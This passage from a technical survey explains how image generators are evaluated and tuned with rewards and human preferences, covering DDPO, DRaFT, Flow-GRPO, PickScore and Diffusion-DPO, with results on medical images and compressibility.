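| Narrowing of the artery, four grades | 3.47 | 65.3% of images |

The images of narrowed arteries combine several views, and the expert found that these often contradicted one another. For example, the anatomy might show a narrow passage while the blood-flow reading did not fit one. Each part could look right even though no real patient would produce that combination.

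Generated images don't have to be plausible to be useful, either. A clinician could tell Nano Banana's chest X-rays from real ones 76 per cent of the time, but a classifier trained on them still worked. Peng and colleagues measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. On one large set of real X-rays, a classifier trained only on generated images scored 0.877 for pneumonia, against 0.908 for one trained on the same number of real images. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but each classifier was trained on only 220 images, and the study wasn't designed to prove that the two sources are equally good.

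On another set of X-rays, cropping the lower 30 per cent of each generated image raised the AUROC from 0.643 to 0.792. The crop removed a watermark and parts of the body that a chest X-ray shouldn't show.

A generated image can also match its label because of an irrelevant feature. In *The Beauty or the Beast*, Xing, Nan and colleagues (2023) used a set of children's chest X-rays in which most of the healthy images had a letter R in about the same place. A GAN reproduced the letter accurately, but a diffusion model garbled it. In a small test, experts identified 80 per cent of the diffusion model's images as fake.

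The researchers pre-trained one classifier on each set of generated images, then adjusted only its last layer on real ones. At first, the GAN's images seemed slightly better for training than real images. After the lettering was cropped out, the classifier trained on the GAN's images scored 13.3 points below the one trained on real images, while the one trained on the diffusion model's images scored only 0.64 points below. The GAN-trained classifier had probably learned to rely on the R. The more realistic generator was less useful here because it had copied a flaw in the data.

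This complicates the use of classifier accuracy as a final test, because a classifier can pass by relying on the flaw if the real test images share it. Even the body-mass scans slightly improved a program that predicts body mass, and Peng and colleagues say they can't tell whether it learned real signs of body mass or something else in the images. Expert review and classifier tests therefore catch different errors, so medical image generators should be evaluated with both.

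Expert feedback can also be used to correct an image directly, without tuning the model. A reviewer complained that kidney stones in some generated CT scans were too round or looked fake. Peng and colleagues gave those comments to Nano Banana as editing instructions for ten scans, and the average plausibility score rose from 3.10 to 4.30. They didn't test whether training on the edited scans improved a classifier.

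### Choosing images by their effect on the classifier

Another option is to leave the generator unchanged and filter its output, for example by having doctors review the images. In a 2026 study by Nagi and colleagues, pediatric dermatologists approved or rejected each generated image, and a classifier did better when trained with only the approved generated images than with all of them or none.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026) judged automatic quality scores by how well a classifier performed when trained on the images each score selected. They generated 275,472 images of seven kinds of skin lesion and used 16 scores, one at a time, to select training sets of 8,012 images. They then trained a classifier on each set and measured its performance with F2, a variant of F1 that penalises missed lesions more heavily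 than false alarms.

FID worked better here than it did on ordinary photographs. Images from the generator setting with the best FID gave an average F2 of 0.511, against 0.475 for images chosen at random. Choosing by FID raised F2 from 0.548 to 0.680 for vascular lesions, but gave no measurable advantage for dermatofibromas, a rare kind of harmless lump. No score was best for all seven kinds of lesion.

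They therefore built a selection method that weights each score separately for each kind of lesion, according to how useful it had proved. They added the selected images to the real ones and tested the classifiers on photographs that had played no part in the selection:

| Training images | Average F2 |
|---|---|
| Real only | 0.515 |
| Real plus random generated images | 0.556 |
| Real plus images selected by FID | 0.570 |
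| Real plus images selected by the new method | 0.584 to 0.587 |

The largest gain comes from adding generated images at all, although the figure for real images rests on a single run. The new method's advantage over FID is small but statistically significant with the Swin-B classifier, and it disappeared with ResNet-50. An image's usefulness thus depends partly on the classifier trained on it, which no score of the image alone can capture.

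The images selected as useful were closer than randomly chosen ones to the photographs of real patients in the training set, which raises a privacy concern. The new method can exclude images that are too similar to a training photograph. At the strictest setting, this removed 13.4 per cent of the pool with no measurable loss in F2, but the selected images were still closer to the training photographs than random ones. This doesn't prove that the generator copied any patient's photograph, because with the loosest settings the selected images were about as close to the training photographs as new real photographs are, and random images may be further away partly because more of them are bad.

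## Making images that compress well

In most of the medical cases, an image that served its purpose better was also a better image in general. Usefulness and general quality are much easier to tell apart when the purpose is a certain file size. No prompt can control file size, but a computer can measure it exactly by saving the image. Black and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make images with small JPEG files and, separately, to make images with large ones. The reward was the file size in kilobytes, with a minus sign for the first task. Every image was 512 by 512 pixels, so only its content could change the file size.

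The experiment is a useful test case because its goal is exact and has nothing to do with taste, which makes it easy to see what training on a reward does to the pictures. A tuned generator isn't needed to get a small file, since any image editor can save a picture at a lower JPEG quality.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

Only a finished picture has a file size, and calculating the probability of a finished picture is intractable, as the first section explained. The method that Black and colleagues developed, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), avoids this problem by treating every denoising step as a separate decision. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning:

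- The state is the prompt $c$, the noise level $t$ and the current noisy picture $x_t$.
- The action is the slightly cleaner picture $x_{t-1}$.
- The policy, which is the rule for choosing actions, is the denoising network.
- The reward is zero until the last step, when it becomes $r(x_0,c)$.

The probability of a single step is easy to calculate. The program uses the network to compute a mean $\mu_\theta$ and then adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size $\sigma_t$, so

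$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)=\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\,\sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Apart from a constant, the log probability of a step is $-\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\|^2/2\sigma_t^2$. This is exact, unlike the bound used in ordinary training.

Tuning then alternates between making pictures and adjusting the network. The program generates 256 pictures in 50 steps each, keeps all the intermediate versions, scores the finished ones, and moves the network's weights in the direction

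$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\right]$$

Training makes every step that led to a high-scoring picture more probable. Black and colleagues first subtract the average reward for the same prompt from each picture's reward, then divide by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. The program therefore compares pictures of zebras with other pictures of zebras, and makes the steps that led to a worse-than-average one less probable.

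This formula is only valid for pictures made by the current network, so each batch allows just one adjustment. A second version gets four adjustments from each batch by multiplying every term by the ratio

$$\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)}$$

which corrects for the difference between the current network and the one that made the pictures. The correction, known as importance sampling, becomes inaccurate when the two networks differ too much. Black and colleagues therefore clip it, as a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimization does. Once a step's ratio has moved more than 0.0001 from 1 in the direction that raises the reward, the step stops contributing. That is a very small range by the standards of reinforcement learning.

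### The comparison with reward-weighted training

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with repeated rounds of the reward-weighted training that Lee and colleagues had used for number and colour. For the same number of scored pictures, both versions of DDPO earned higher rewards on all three tasks tested, which were small files, large files and a predicted aesthetic score. The version with four adjustments did slightly better than the other. (They later found a bug in the aesthetic scorer, so the file-size results are the cleaner evidence.)

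*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* attributes the reward-weighted method's weaker results to two approximations that DDPO doesn't need. Weighting the likelihood by the reward only roughly maximises the reward, and the denoising loss only approximates the likelihood.

DDPO also trained on more recently generated pictures, because it made a new batch after every 256 pictures, while the reward-weighted method used 10,000 per round. Shorter rounds helped the reward-weighted method up to a point and then harmed it, and it never caught up with DDPO. Unlike reward weighting, DDPO also makes bad pictures less likely, but the effect of this difference went untested.

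### Smaller files and emptier pictures

JPEG uses fewer bytes to store flat areas than fine texture. The model tuned for small files removed the backgrounds from its animal pictures and smoothed the animals, while the model tuned for large files added sharp edges and fine-grained noise.

Both models learned to make the images they were rewarded for, but those images were worse by ordinary standards. Noise is the defect that a diffusion model learns to remove. FID would presumably worsen for both models, since most animal photographs have backgrounds and few are full of noise. By the working test used earlier, this is alignment with hardly any general improvement. A smooth animal on a plain background suits a web page for slow connections, but would be a poor choice for a magazine or for training a classifier.

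File size also doesn't depend on the prompt, so nothing in the reward keeps the animal in the picture. The smallest JPEG is more or less a blank square, and pure noise gives one of the largest. Black and colleagues report that, with enough training, the model destroyed all meaningful content in every task, including those with other rewards. They didn't study how to prevent this. They chose by hand the last saved version of each model before its pictures deteriorated, partly because research on language models suggested that a KL penalty might work no better than stopping early. The successful pictures therefore depended on a person judging whether they were still good enough, which the reward didn't measure.

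### A vision-language model as the judge

Most goals, including prompt fidelity, are harder to measure than file size. To reward prompt fidelity without collecting human labels, Black and colleagues used LLaVA, a vision-language model that answers questions about images in words. They asked it "what is happening in this image?" and used BERTScore to measure how much of the prompt's meaning the answer covered. Each prompt described one of 45 common animals riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes.

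After training, the pictures matched their prompts much better. The original model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on that prompt alone would probably never have helped, because there was no success to reward. The model improved on it by learning from other prompts.

The earlier argument that a reward can't make a model do something it never does needs qualifying. The reward-tilted distribution is defined separately for each prompt, but a single network handles all prompts, so an adjustment that improves images of a bear on a bike can also improve those of a dolphin.

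Tuning also improved results on prompts outside the training set. The model got better at "a capybara washing dishes" and "a duck taking an exam", although the activity in the second was new. A model tuned for aesthetic score on the 45 animals also scored higher on 38 new animals and, to a lesser degree, on everyday objects such as toasters.

Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, which nobody had asked for. Black and colleagues suggest that the generator's training data shows animals doing human activities mostly in illustrations, as Hu and colleagues later argued about bears washing dishes. Black and colleagues also suggest that LLaVA may recognise cartoons more easily, which would make the drift a flaw in the judge rather than a property of the generator.

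LLaVA could be misled by text in a picture. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the image model learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture shows eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas".

### Using the reward's gradient

DDPO needs only a number for each picture, which makes it flexible but slow. If the reward is differentiable, like Chung and colleagues' score for medical images, a program can instead work backwards from the score through the denoising steps to calculate how to change the network's weights. This technique is called backpropagation, and two methods published in 2023 use it.

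Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, call their version DRaFT. They repeated the compression experiment with a differentiable version of JPEG and a slightly different reward:

$$r(x_0)=-\|x_0-d(c(x_0))\|^2$$

where $c$ compresses the picture by a fixed factor of four and $d$ decompresses it. A picture scores well if it survives compression with little damage. The results resembled those of DDPO, with plain backgrounds and little fine detail. When Clark and colleagues reversed the sign, they got dense texture, and too much training produced an octopus with more than eight arms.

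DRaFT improved the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. Backpropagating through only the last of the 50 denoising steps worked better than backpropagating through all 50, because the gradients became too large over long chains. The tuning still affected every step, since they all use the same network.

Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, found that going through every step quickly made the model produce the same picture for every prompt. Their method, AlignProp, goes back through a random number of steps instead. It took 48 minutes to reach a score on a human-preference reward that took DDPO about 23 hours. For compression, they trained a network to predict the JPEG reward and used its gradients. They also averaged the weights of a model tuned for compression and one tuned for aesthetic score:

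| Model | Aesthetic score | Compressibility score |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for compression | 5.32 | 8.32 |
| Average of the two | 6.61 | 7.92 |
| Tuned for aesthetic score | 7.13 | 5.57 |

The two goals conflict, but less than one might expect. The averaged model scores better than both midpoints, 6.23 for aesthetics and 6.95 for compression.

Backpropagation has two main drawbacks. It needs a differentiable reward or a learned imitation of one, and it can start damaging the model's output sooner. Clark and colleagues saw their models collapse into very similar high-scoring pictures. They tried a KL penalty and early stopping, but scaling down the change that tuning had made to the weights worked better than either.

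### Reinforcement learning for newer generators

Reinforcement learning remained attractive because many useful checks, such as counting objects or reading text in a picture, give a score without a convenient gradient. But many newer generators use flow matching, in which the starting noise determines every later denoising step. DDPO then has no step probabilities to adjust and too little random variation to learn from.

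Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by putting randomness back. In flow matching, a noisy picture is a mixture $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$ of an image $x_0$ and noise $x_1$, and the network estimates the velocity $v_\theta$, the direction from image to noise. The usual step of size $\delta$ is $x_{t-\delta}=x_t-\delta v_\theta$. The new step is

$$x_{t-\delta}=x_t-\delta\left[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\right]+\sigma_t\sqrt{\delta}\,\epsilon$$

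The last term adds fresh noise, and the term with $\sigma_t^2$ compensates for it, so in theory the pictures at each noise level keep the same distribution as before. Each step is again an exact Gaussian, so the ratios and clipping from DDPO work here too.

Flow-GRPO generates a group of 24 pictures for each prompt and gives picture $i$ the advantage

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_{24})}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_{24})}$$

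which takes the place of the reward in the update. This is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from language-model training. A KL penalty keeps each step close to that of the base model. Training pictures get only 10 denoising steps, compared with 40 in normal use. They look rough, but the program can still tell which are better, and training runs more than four times faster.

Simple rules determine the rewards. If a prompt asks for $N$ objects and an object detector finds $M$, the counting reward is $1-|M-N|/N$. If the requested text has $L$ characters and the text in the image needs $e$ single-character corrections to match it, the text reward is $\max(0, 1-e/L)$.

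After Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, its score on GenEval, the test of object composition described earlier, rose from 63 to 95 per cent. Accuracy rose from 50 to 95 per cent on counting and from 24 to 99 per cent on spatial position. In a separate run, accuracy at rendering text rose from 59 to 92 per cent. A model trained on prompts for two to four objects drew five or six objects correctly 48 per cent of the time, up from 13 per cent before training.

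They also measured what happened to image quality on a separate set of prompts. DeQA is an automatic score for freedom from blur and other distortions:

| Tuning | Task accuracy | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, no KL penalty | 95% | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval, KL penalty | 95% | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text, no KL penalty | 93% | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
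| Text, KL penalty | 92% | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |

Models trained without the penalty are just as accurate, but their pictures are clearly worse. The penalty keeps quality close to the original, although training takes longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty isn't equivalent to stopping training early, contrary to the suggestion that Black and colleagues had relied on.

### New abilities or better odds?

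A jump from 63 to 95 per cent could mean that the model learned something new, or that it now does reliably what it already did sometimes. To distinguish between these explanations, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, generated 32 pictures for each of GenEval's 553 prompts with both the original model and the tuned one. They required the exact number of objects, which is stricter than the official rule.

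For single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, the original model could already produce a correct picture for nearly every prompt within 32 attempts. One picture from the tuned model was as good as the best of 4 to 10 from the original. A user could get much of that gain by generating several pictures with the original model and using the detector to pick one.

The results for spatial relations were different. The original model put objects in the right places in 16 per cent of its pictures and never succeeded on 31 of the 100 prompts. The tuned model succeeded in 94 per cent of its pictures overall and in 93 per cent of those for the same 31 prompts. Even with 128 attempts per prompt, the original model solved only 89 per cent of the prompts.

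Zhang and Liu's explanation resembles the one for the dolphin on a bike. The original model could often draw both objects, but phrases such as "left of" had little effect on the image, whatever the objects were. A correction learned on some prompts could therefore help on many others. They didn't measure this mechanism directly, and their smaller training runs only partly fit it. Among prompts that had never succeeded, those whose objects had appeared in training improved first, and the others improved more slowly, so what the model learned about "left of" depended partly on the objects.

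Along with these gains, the pictures became less varied. The average difference between pictures for the same prompt fell by about a third, even with the KL penalty, and it fell most for spatial relations. Part of this drop is harmless, because some of the earlier variety came from wrong pictures.

The accuracy figures also depend on a fallible detector, which was used for both the reward and the test. For "a purple bear", the original model generated a purple toy, which the detector classified as a teddy bear and marked wrong. The model tuned with the KL penalty kept generating toys. The model tuned without it generated the animal and passed every time, but all its pictures now had the same pale background.

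### Faster methods and the return of reward weighting

Later methods have made this kind of training more efficient. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) needs no step probabilities and reports up to 25 times the efficiency of Flow-GRPO. It adds new noise to finished pictures and trains on them with the ordinary denoising objective, contrasting good pictures with bad ones. *Flow-Map GRPO* (2026) extends reinforcement learning to generators that need only a few steps. Text accuracy rose from 35 to 85 per cent for one such generator and from 49 to 89 per cent for another.

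*Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching* (Luo, 2026) shows that DiffusionNFT and several similar methods are essentially reward-weighted training, with each picture weighted by its reward minus the average reward for its prompt. Below-average pictures thus get negative weights. Some of these methods match or beat Flow-GRPO's 95 per cent on GenEval, so the poor results for reward weighting in 2023 may have come more from the lack of negative weights than from the denoising loss.

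But negative weights can make training unstable. Luo proves that subtracting the average is harmless only when the network being trained matches the distribution that produced the pictures, and classifier-free guidance breaks that match. Luo's method, iTDM, trains a small additional network to track that distribution. With guidance, it brought Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to 97 per cent on GenEval and 96 per cent on text, while three other methods reached at most 93 and 76 per cent.

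Two of the rivals reached 97 per cent on text without guidance by putting the words on plain backgrounds with no scene. One model's aesthetic score was 3.52, compared with 5.13 for the untuned model without guidance. Luo's method also lost quality without guidance, scoring 4.48. An empty background makes text easier to read and files smaller, and neither reward measures whether the image has a scene.

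## Images that users prefer

A person comparing two pictures can notice a missing scene or a third arm without anyone having written a rule about it. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected such comparisons from people who actually wanted the pictures. Their web app worked like this:

1. The user types a prompt, and the app shows two generated pictures.
2. The user picks one or declares a tie.
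3. The app replaces the rejected picture with a new one and asks again, until the user changes the prompt.

The pictures came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, early versions of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The app also varied the strength of classifier-free guidance. 6,394 users made nearly 969,000 choices on 66,798 prompts. The experiments below used a filtered set of about 584,000 choices.

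Kirstain and colleagues recruited users through social media instead of paying annotators, because a paid annotator has no picture in mind. The users' prompts include "A panda bear as a mad scientist" and "product photo of a sneakers". They argue that people mainly use image generators to depict fictional scenes, which a camera can't capture, so captions of ordinary photographs are unrepresentative test prompts.

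### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each picture a hidden score $r$ and assumes that the probability of preferring picture A to picture B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If picture A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0, people should choose A over B, and B over C, 73 per cent of the time. They should choose A over C 88 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared those two. Adding 10 to every score would not change these predictions, so the scores rank the pictures without showing whether any of them is good enough to use.

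PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on their data, is a version of CLIP. To get a score, it multiplies the embeddings of the picture and the prompt together entry by entry and adds up the results. For each pair, training compares the predicted probabilities $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ with the user's actual choice, written as 1 and 0 for a clear preference or as 0.5 and 0.5 for a tie. The loss is

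$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{2}p_i\,(\log p_i-\log\hat p_i)$$

With scores of 2 and 1 again, the loss is 0.31 if the user chose A and 1.31 if the user chose B. For a tie, the loss is 0.12, and training reduces this loss by moving the two scores closer together. Some users made many choices on one prompt, so each choice gets less weight the more often its prompt appears.

### PickScore and FID on nine generators

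Kirstain and colleagues then tested whether PickScore or FID better matches people's rankings of generators. They took 100 captions from a standard collection of photographs and had nine generators each make a picture for every caption. People ranked the nine pictures for each caption, which gave each generator a win rate. PickScore's win rates had a correlation of 0.917 with the human ones. FID's correlation was −0.900, meaning that the generators people liked most tended to have the worst FID.

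Kirstain and colleagues suspect that guidance explains the reversed correlation. FID ignores the prompt, which alone might have led to a correlation near zero. The nine generators were three models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, each run at guidance strengths of 3, 6 and 9. Stronger guidance tends to make pictures more vivid, which people usually like, but it also makes them less like the photographs FID compares them with. Users of the app also tended to prefer SDXL at a guidance strength of 9 to the same model at 3.

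This is good evidence that FID can rank generators backwards, but it can't show that FID always does. Nine related generators are a small sample, and all nine are long out of date. They were also tested only with strong guidance. Stable Diffusion counts plain conditioning as 1, so its settings of 3, 6 and 9 correspond to $w=2$, 5 and 8 in the formula from the first section. Ho and Salimans got their best FID on ImageNet at $w=0.3$, where it was much better than at $w=0$. If people also preferred the images made at $w=0.3$ to those made at $w=0$, FID and human preference would agree over that range.

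The same doubt applies to the 0.917 correlation. If the nine generators differed mainly in vividness, any score that rises with vividness would have done well. In a larger comparison, with 14,000 choices by real users and 45 combinations of generator and guidance setting, PickScore's correlation with the users' ranking fell to 0.790. That was still higher than the correlations for the reward models HPS (0.670) and ImageReward (0.492) and for plain CLIP (0.313). The comparison didn't include FID.

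Kirstain and colleagues recommend PickScore for evaluating future generators. Using it makes sense if the images are meant to please the person who wrote the prompt, but would be a mistake if they are meant as training data, since the strong guidance that people like made Stable Diffusion's images worse for training a classifier.

### Predicting somebody else's choice

PickScore also predicted users' choices better than other people did. The test used 500 choices on prompts that were absent from the training data. A prediction earned one point if it matched the user's answer and half a point if exactly one of the two was a tie:

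| Who or what predicted the choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 56.8% |
| Automatic predictor of beauty | 56.8% |
| CLIP | 60.8% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% |
| HPS | 66.7% |
| Other people | 68.0% |
| PickScore | 70.5% |

Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman, but they qualify the term. The "other people" were their friends and colleagues, who saw the prompt and the two pictures but didn't know what the user had in mind. PickScore outperformed them, which is a much lower bar than outperforming the user. The lead is also small. With 500 choices, chance alone can shift each figure by about two points, and the researchers tuned how readily each automatic score declared a tie.

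People who could see everything except the user's intention predicted users' choices only about 11 points better than random guessing. Some of the shortfall must come from inconsistency, since users sometimes choose carelessly or have no strong view, but some probably comes from not knowing what the user wanted the image for. A stranger shown the prompt "three red cups on a wooden table" and two pictures will pick the prettier one or the one with the right number of cups. The shop owner might reject both because neither has room for the price.

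PickScore doesn't have that information either. Its advantage presumably comes from having learned what users tend to like from hundreds of thousands of choices by similar users. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of 100 prompts and let PickScore choose one. People preferred its choice to an ordinary picture from the same generator 71.4 per cent of the time, and to the beauty predictor's choice 85.1 per cent of the time. Compared with CLIP, though, PickScore sometimes picked a more attractive picture that matched the prompt less well.

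### Training on the pairs without a reward model

Engineers can tune a generator on a reward model like PickScore using the methods in the previous section. Direct preference optimisation, which Wang and colleagues used on skin images, does not need a reward model. Wallace and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models in 2023 under the name Diffusion-DPO.

It starts from the reward-tilted distribution, the best possible generator for a given reward and KL penalty. Rearranging that formula gives the reward in terms of the generator:

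$$r(x,c)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x|c)}{p_{\text{base}}(x|c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

Any generator is therefore the best one for some reward, and we can find that reward by comparing the generator with its base model. The constant $Z(c)$ depends only on the prompt, which is the same for both pictures in a pair, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other in the Bradley-Terry model. We can then train the generator until its implied reward predicts people's choices.

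The probabilities in this formula are intractable for a diffusion model, so Diffusion-DPO replaces them with denoising errors. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, set out the resulting loss. In the notation used here, let

$$\Delta(x)=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t,c)\|^2$$

be the error of the tuned network on a noisy picture minus the error of the base model. A negative value means that tuning has made the network better at denoising that picture. With $x^+$ for the preferred picture and $x^-$ for the rejected one, the loss is

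$$L=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-B\,\big[\Delta(x^+)-\Delta(x^-)\big]\Big)$$

where the constant $B$ combines $\beta$, the number of noise levels and a weight. The loss falls when the network improves on the preferred picture by more than it improves on the rejected one. No new pictures are necessary during training, which makes the method much simpler than reinforcement learning.

Here is an invented example with $B=1{,}000$ and a base model whose error is 0.100 on both pictures:

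| Tuned network | Error on preferred picture | Error on rejected picture | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.69 |
| Better on the preferred picture | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.05 |
| Worse on both | 0.102 | 0.105 | 0.05 |

The last two rows have the same loss, although the last network has become worse at denoising even the picture people liked. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that, in practice, the error on preferred pictures can keep rising while the gap between the two pictures widens, and that the generator drifts towards oversaturated or distorted images. It proposes an update rule intended to stop the error on preferred pictures from rising.

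The base model acts as an anchor in this loss. When Kang and colleagues replaced this anchor with the current network every 32 training steps, the generator stopped making plausible images. Letting the anchor move only a limited distance worked better than keeping it fixed. Combined with more emphasis on the early denoising steps, which settle a picture's layout, this raised the average win rate over untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 69 to 79 per cent, as measured by automatic scores including PickScore.

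### When comparisons help

Simply training on the preferred pictures and ignoring the rejected ones is an obvious alternative. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, compared the two approaches on the newer Pick-a-Pic data, which has 851,293 pairs once ties are removed. These are the average ImageReward scores on Pick-a-Pic prompts:

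| Tuning | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | 0.51 |
| Preferred pictures only | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.08 | 0.76 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 did far better by copying the preferred pictures, while the newer SDXL gained more from the comparisons. A likely reason is that the pictures in the data came from early SDXL and Dreamlike Photoreal. Stable Diffusion 1.5 could improve by imitating them, but they were no better than SDXL's own output. The difference between a preferred and a rejected picture can still show a model how to improve when neither is worth copying.

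Human ratings are better evidence than scores from ImageReward, which is a model. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, applied Diffusion-DPO to generators with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. On 128 captions, with about three voters for each comparison, people preferred the tuned versions for following the prompt and for general quality. *InPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people preferred SDXL tuned with its variant of Diffusion-DPO, which takes only 400 training steps, to both untuned SDXL and SDXL tuned with Diffusion-DPO.

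A less favourable result comes from Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026), in *Seeing Through Preferences*. They tuned SDXL with Diffusion-DPO on 7,459 pairs labelled by people, then again on pairs made with their own method, PrefLens. PrefLens takes each preferred picture and makes damaged copies of it, with noise, blur, warping or missing regions, to serve as the rejected side. Three people ranked the results for 100 prompts from each of three test sets. The table shows how often each version came first:

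| Test prompts | Untuned SDXL | Human-labelled pairs | PrefLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 19.7% | 20.0% | 60.3% |
| PartiPrompts | 11.2% | 19.4% | 69.4% |
| GenAIBench | 16.1% | 21.2% | 62.7% |

The human-labelled pairs gave little or no advantage on two of the three sets. On those two sets, Stable Diffusion 1.5 did slightly worse after tuning on the pairs than without tuning. A few thousand pairs may be too few.

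Much of what raters rewarded in PrefLens's results may have been the absence of defects, so its success does not clearly show that these methods teach a generator people's tastes. Hardly anyone wants a blurred or warped picture, so learning to avoid such damage is mostly general quality improvement by the working test used earlier. Human choices still matter because they determine which pictures PrefLens starts from. Some taste could also enter through ImageReward and a beauty predictor, which PrefLens uses to select the damaged copies.

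### Choosing good pictures instead of comparing bad ones

Another approach is to find a small number of excellent pictures and train on those. In *Emu*, Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) at Meta did this with a generator already trained on 1.1 billion captioned images. Automatic filters reduced a pool of billions of pictures to 200,000. Annotators cut these to 20,000, and specialists who knew the principles of photography chose the final 2,000. The team had new captions written for all 2,000.

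Five annotators then compared each pair of pictures from the tuned and untuned generators. They preferred the look of the tuned generator's pictures in 82.9 per cent of cases on PartiPrompts and 91.2 per cent on prompts based on real users' requests. On PartiPrompts, the tuned generator's pictures also matched the prompt better in 36.7 per cent of comparisons and worse in 21.0 per cent, with the rest tied. Dai and colleagues suggest that the hand-written captions explain the better match to prompts, which would fit the results for DALL-E 3.

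Tuning on only 100 pictures was enough for the generator to win most comparisons with SDXL on looks. Its share of wins rose from 24.8 per cent before tuning to 60.3 per cent after 100 pictures and 67.0 per cent after 2,000. Dai and colleagues think that the generator could already make beautiful pictures and that tuning restricts it to doing so. They had to stop training while the loss was still falling, because the generator would otherwise have begun to lose its range of subjects.

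The annotators who judged looks didn't see the captions, so the 82.9 per cent measures how attractive the pictures were to people who didn't know what had been requested or why. The selection rules favoured vibrant colours and strong contrast, and penalised pictures with all the main subjects on one side of the frame. A picture with three cups on the right and an empty space on the left for the price would have lost marks, although the shop needs that layout. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are subjective and depend on culture, and expect the same method to work for other tastes.

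In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) combine curated pictures with comparisons. They point out that many preferred pictures in Pick-a-Pic have garbled details or unnatural colours, and that a label only shows which of two flawed pictures is better. The preferred picture in each of their pairs is always a professional photograph. To make the rejected picture, a program finds the most eye-catching part of the photograph and has an old version of Stable Diffusion redraw it, usually less well. The generator first learns to make pictures more like the photographs in general, then trains on the pairs with Diffusion-DPO.

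They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way and tested it on DrawBench, the set of difficult prompts mentioned earlier. HPSv3 is a newer relative of HPS, and DeQA measures freedom from distortion:

| Tuning | Pairs | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 22.42 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
| Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic | 851,000 | 22.70 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
| Photographs as the preferred side | 512 | 22.80 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

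In a study with 18 participants and 60 prompts, people also preferred the version tuned on photographs to the versions it was compared with.

The contrast between 512 pairs and 851,000 is smaller than it looks, because Chen and colleagues chose the 512 photographs using PickScore, which was trained on more than half a million human choices. They also kept only photographs that were more colourful than average. The photographs came from the collection published with HPSv3, which may inflate the gain on the HPSv3 score.

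The images may not need to be real photographs, either. When Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with popular AI-generated pictures from the website Civitai, all six of their automatic scores were higher than with photographs. Those scores may favour the look of generated pictures, since several were trained on choices between such pictures. But the result suggests that careful selection matters at least as much as realism, as one would expect if Kirstain and colleagues are right that people mostly want fiction.

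### Differences between users

All these methods train one generator for all users, although users have different preferences. Suppose three quarters of users prefer a vivid version of a picture and a quarter prefer a muted one. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put the vivid version ahead by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. A generator strongly optimized with these scores as its reward would make vivid pictures for everyone, including the users who prefer muted ones.

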